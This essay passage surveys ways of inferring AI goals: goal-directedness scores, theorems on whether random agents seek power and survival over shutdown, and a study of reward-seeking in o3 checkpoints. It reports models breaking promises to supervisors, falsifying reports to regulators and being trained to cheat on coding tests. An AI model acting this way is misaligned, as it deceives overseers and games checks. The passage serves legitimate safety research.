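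He illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers who trade pretend shares. They don't care about the pretend money and only want to push share prices to their favourite silly numbers, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another commenter objects that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who traded sensibly. That is plausible for a market, where whoever ends up with money has influence, whether or not they wanted the money. In AI training, the equivalent of money is whatever the developers reward.

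Yudkowsky is probably right that training on results removes a lot of wasteful behaviour. However, behaviour that scores highly in training is optimal under many different rewards, including its own indicator reward. Even if we know that a system no longer behaves wastefully, we still have to find out what its goal is.

### Scoring behaviour against a stated goal

Since every system maximises some utility function, one can ask how well a particular utility function predicts a system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$ in a sequential problem, the score is

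$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy for $U$, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$, so a larger $\beta$ means less noise, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The difference in brackets is positive when the softmax policy predicts an action better than random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues use softmax policies because these are the most random policies that achieve a given expected utility, and so add the fewest assumptions about how the system behaves.

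In their example, a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The softmax policy with $\beta=\log 2$ does the same, and the average log probability that it gives to the mouse's moves is

$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx -0.50.$$

The figure for a coin toss is $\log 0.5\approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves.

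A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Without this change, a high score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they can score the behaviour against each one in a class and take the highest score. When the only outcomes are "cheese" and "no cheese", three utility functions are enough: one that assigns more utility to cheese, one that assigns more to no cheese, and one that assigns the same to both. A mouse that always turns left then scores 0, since its behaviour has nothing to do with the cheese. But if the outcome includes the direction of the turn, the same mouse scores 0.69.

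MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions and take any form, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. They recommend leaving the actions out of the outcomes, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. Leaving out the actions helps only if the remaining variables don't reveal them. The mouse that always turns left also ends up on the left, so it still gets the maximum score if the outcome is its final position. In general, describing the outcomes more finely can raise the highest score in the class but never lower it.

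MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment on a grid of 40 squares. They widened the target from one square to four and scored the best policy for each target. The score against the true reward fell as the target grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function on states. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did.

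Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score measures an objective property of a system. In one of their cases, a mouse is in a maze without cheese. No route leads to cheese, so all routes serve that goal equally well, and wandering is indistinguishable from searching. In another, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues have an adequate answer to both. The score is 0 because the behaviour gives no evidence of a goal, and they warn that this doesn't show the system lacks one.

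Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from a goal with the same conditions plus one more. If all the cheese in the maze is cheddar, the goals "cheese" and "cheddar" get the same score.

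Putting brie in the maze can separate those two goals, but some conditions will always remain untested. The score therefore depends on the observer's choice of outcomes, but it isn't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the outcomes, the environment and the policy will calculate the same score.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about inferring a system's goals by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about looking inside systems in general, because the study they were criticising used internal activity, not raw weights.

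### Do AI systems seek power by default?

If we can't tell what an AI system's goals are, we might still predict what it will do by asking what would help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom suggested survival and resources, and later writers have added power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) tests the idea by choosing an agent's utilities at random.

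Tarsney assumes a finite set of at least three outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility. He treats the agent's utilities as random and assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely the whole assignment is, that no range of utilities has probability zero, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

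Suppose one choice leaves the agent with all the lotteries that another would, plus some more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to take the choice with more lotteries. It is almost certain to take that choice if the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one, so that the agent could improve on any lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. He applies this to survival, since a machine that stays on can do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had been off.

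He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest has an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. To know which situation a random agent is more likely to prefer, we would have to know which kind of agent is more common.

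Tarsney's conclusion about survival depends on how one divides outcomes. It requires "off" and "on but doing nothing" to be the same outcome, or at least to lead to the same ones. If outcomes are whole histories, a machine that has chosen to stay on can no longer reach any history in which it chose to switch off. The two choices then have no outcomes in common, so neither set of lotteries can contain the other, and the theorems about larger sets, though still true, do not apply to any choice.

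Tarsney's looser definition of power avoids this difficulty. It compares how wide a range of lotteries each choice offers, regardless of which outcomes they involve. A random agent is at least as likely to take the choice with more power in this sense as the one with less. But a small example shows that the answer can depend on how one counts outcomes.

Suppose a machine can shut down or carry on with one of three projects, which makes four outcomes. If its utilities are assigned at random and no two are equal, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the machine carries on with probability 3/4. Now suppose the machine can also choose one of nine farewell messages before shutting down. If the message isn't part of the outcome, the probability is still 3/4. If each message makes a different outcome, nine of the twelve outcomes involve shutting down, and the probability of carrying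 on falls to 1/4. If the machine can attach the same nine messages to each project, 27 of the 36 outcomes involve carrying on, and the probability returns to 3/4.

To assign utilities at random to an agent whose goals we don't know, we must therefore first decide which differences between outcomes get separate utilities. The view that machines won't care about farewell messages may well be right, but it is an assumption about their goals.

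Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He concedes that no behaviour would then be almost certain, but suggests that an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. In that case, random agents might still seek power more often than not. He says he hasn't argued that real AI systems have anything like random goals. His results matter most for a system with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. But he notes that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough.

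### Separating two goals by changing beliefs

An AI system's goals come from its training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the system's answers. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a system whose goal is to score well will behave just like one whose goal is to do what the developer intends, so no amount of ordinary behaviour can show which goal a system has.

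*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. It was published in July with a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, without safety training. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and a late version answered 4.

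Tests like this are unreliable because a model may recognise them as tests. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of through the prompt. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which implied that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that implied the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

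| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the second condition, the opposite of what a model that followed the leadership's wishes would do. The difference was much larger for the late version. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

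The documents had to describe the grader as disagreeing with another party. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models inferred that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

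They also used style choices with no moral significance, such as single or double quotation marks. For a feature $f$ and its opposite $\neg f$, they calculated

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where the first term is how often a model uses $f$ after learning that the grader prefers it and the developer prefers the opposite, and the second is how often it uses $f$ when those preferences are swapped. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. To average over features and tests, they converted the rates to log odds. Across 14 coding tests, the difference in the grader's favour grew during training, while differences between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

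Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to cheat on coding tests. On a choice of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b after this training, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every case, but on three of the four tests the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible but means that the check was only partly successful.

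The experiment works for the same reason as locking the cat flap, and it also requires the goal to stay the same. Højmark and colleagues have to assume that the invented documents changed each copy's beliefs and nothing else that matters. If each copy had its own reward, just as the cat might have a different one in each house, we could learn nothing about the original model by comparing the copies.

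They must also assume that the model treats "what the grader rewards" as a single kind of outcome, whether the grader rewards honesty or double quotation marks. Some evidence supports this, since models that followed the grader's preference on one style choice tended to follow it on the others. A separate preference for each style would not explain why a model's choices followed its beliefs about the grader.

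The researchers chose the candidate goals, so the method compares only the influence of the parties they named. They acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The experiment also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model with a further purpose would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it.
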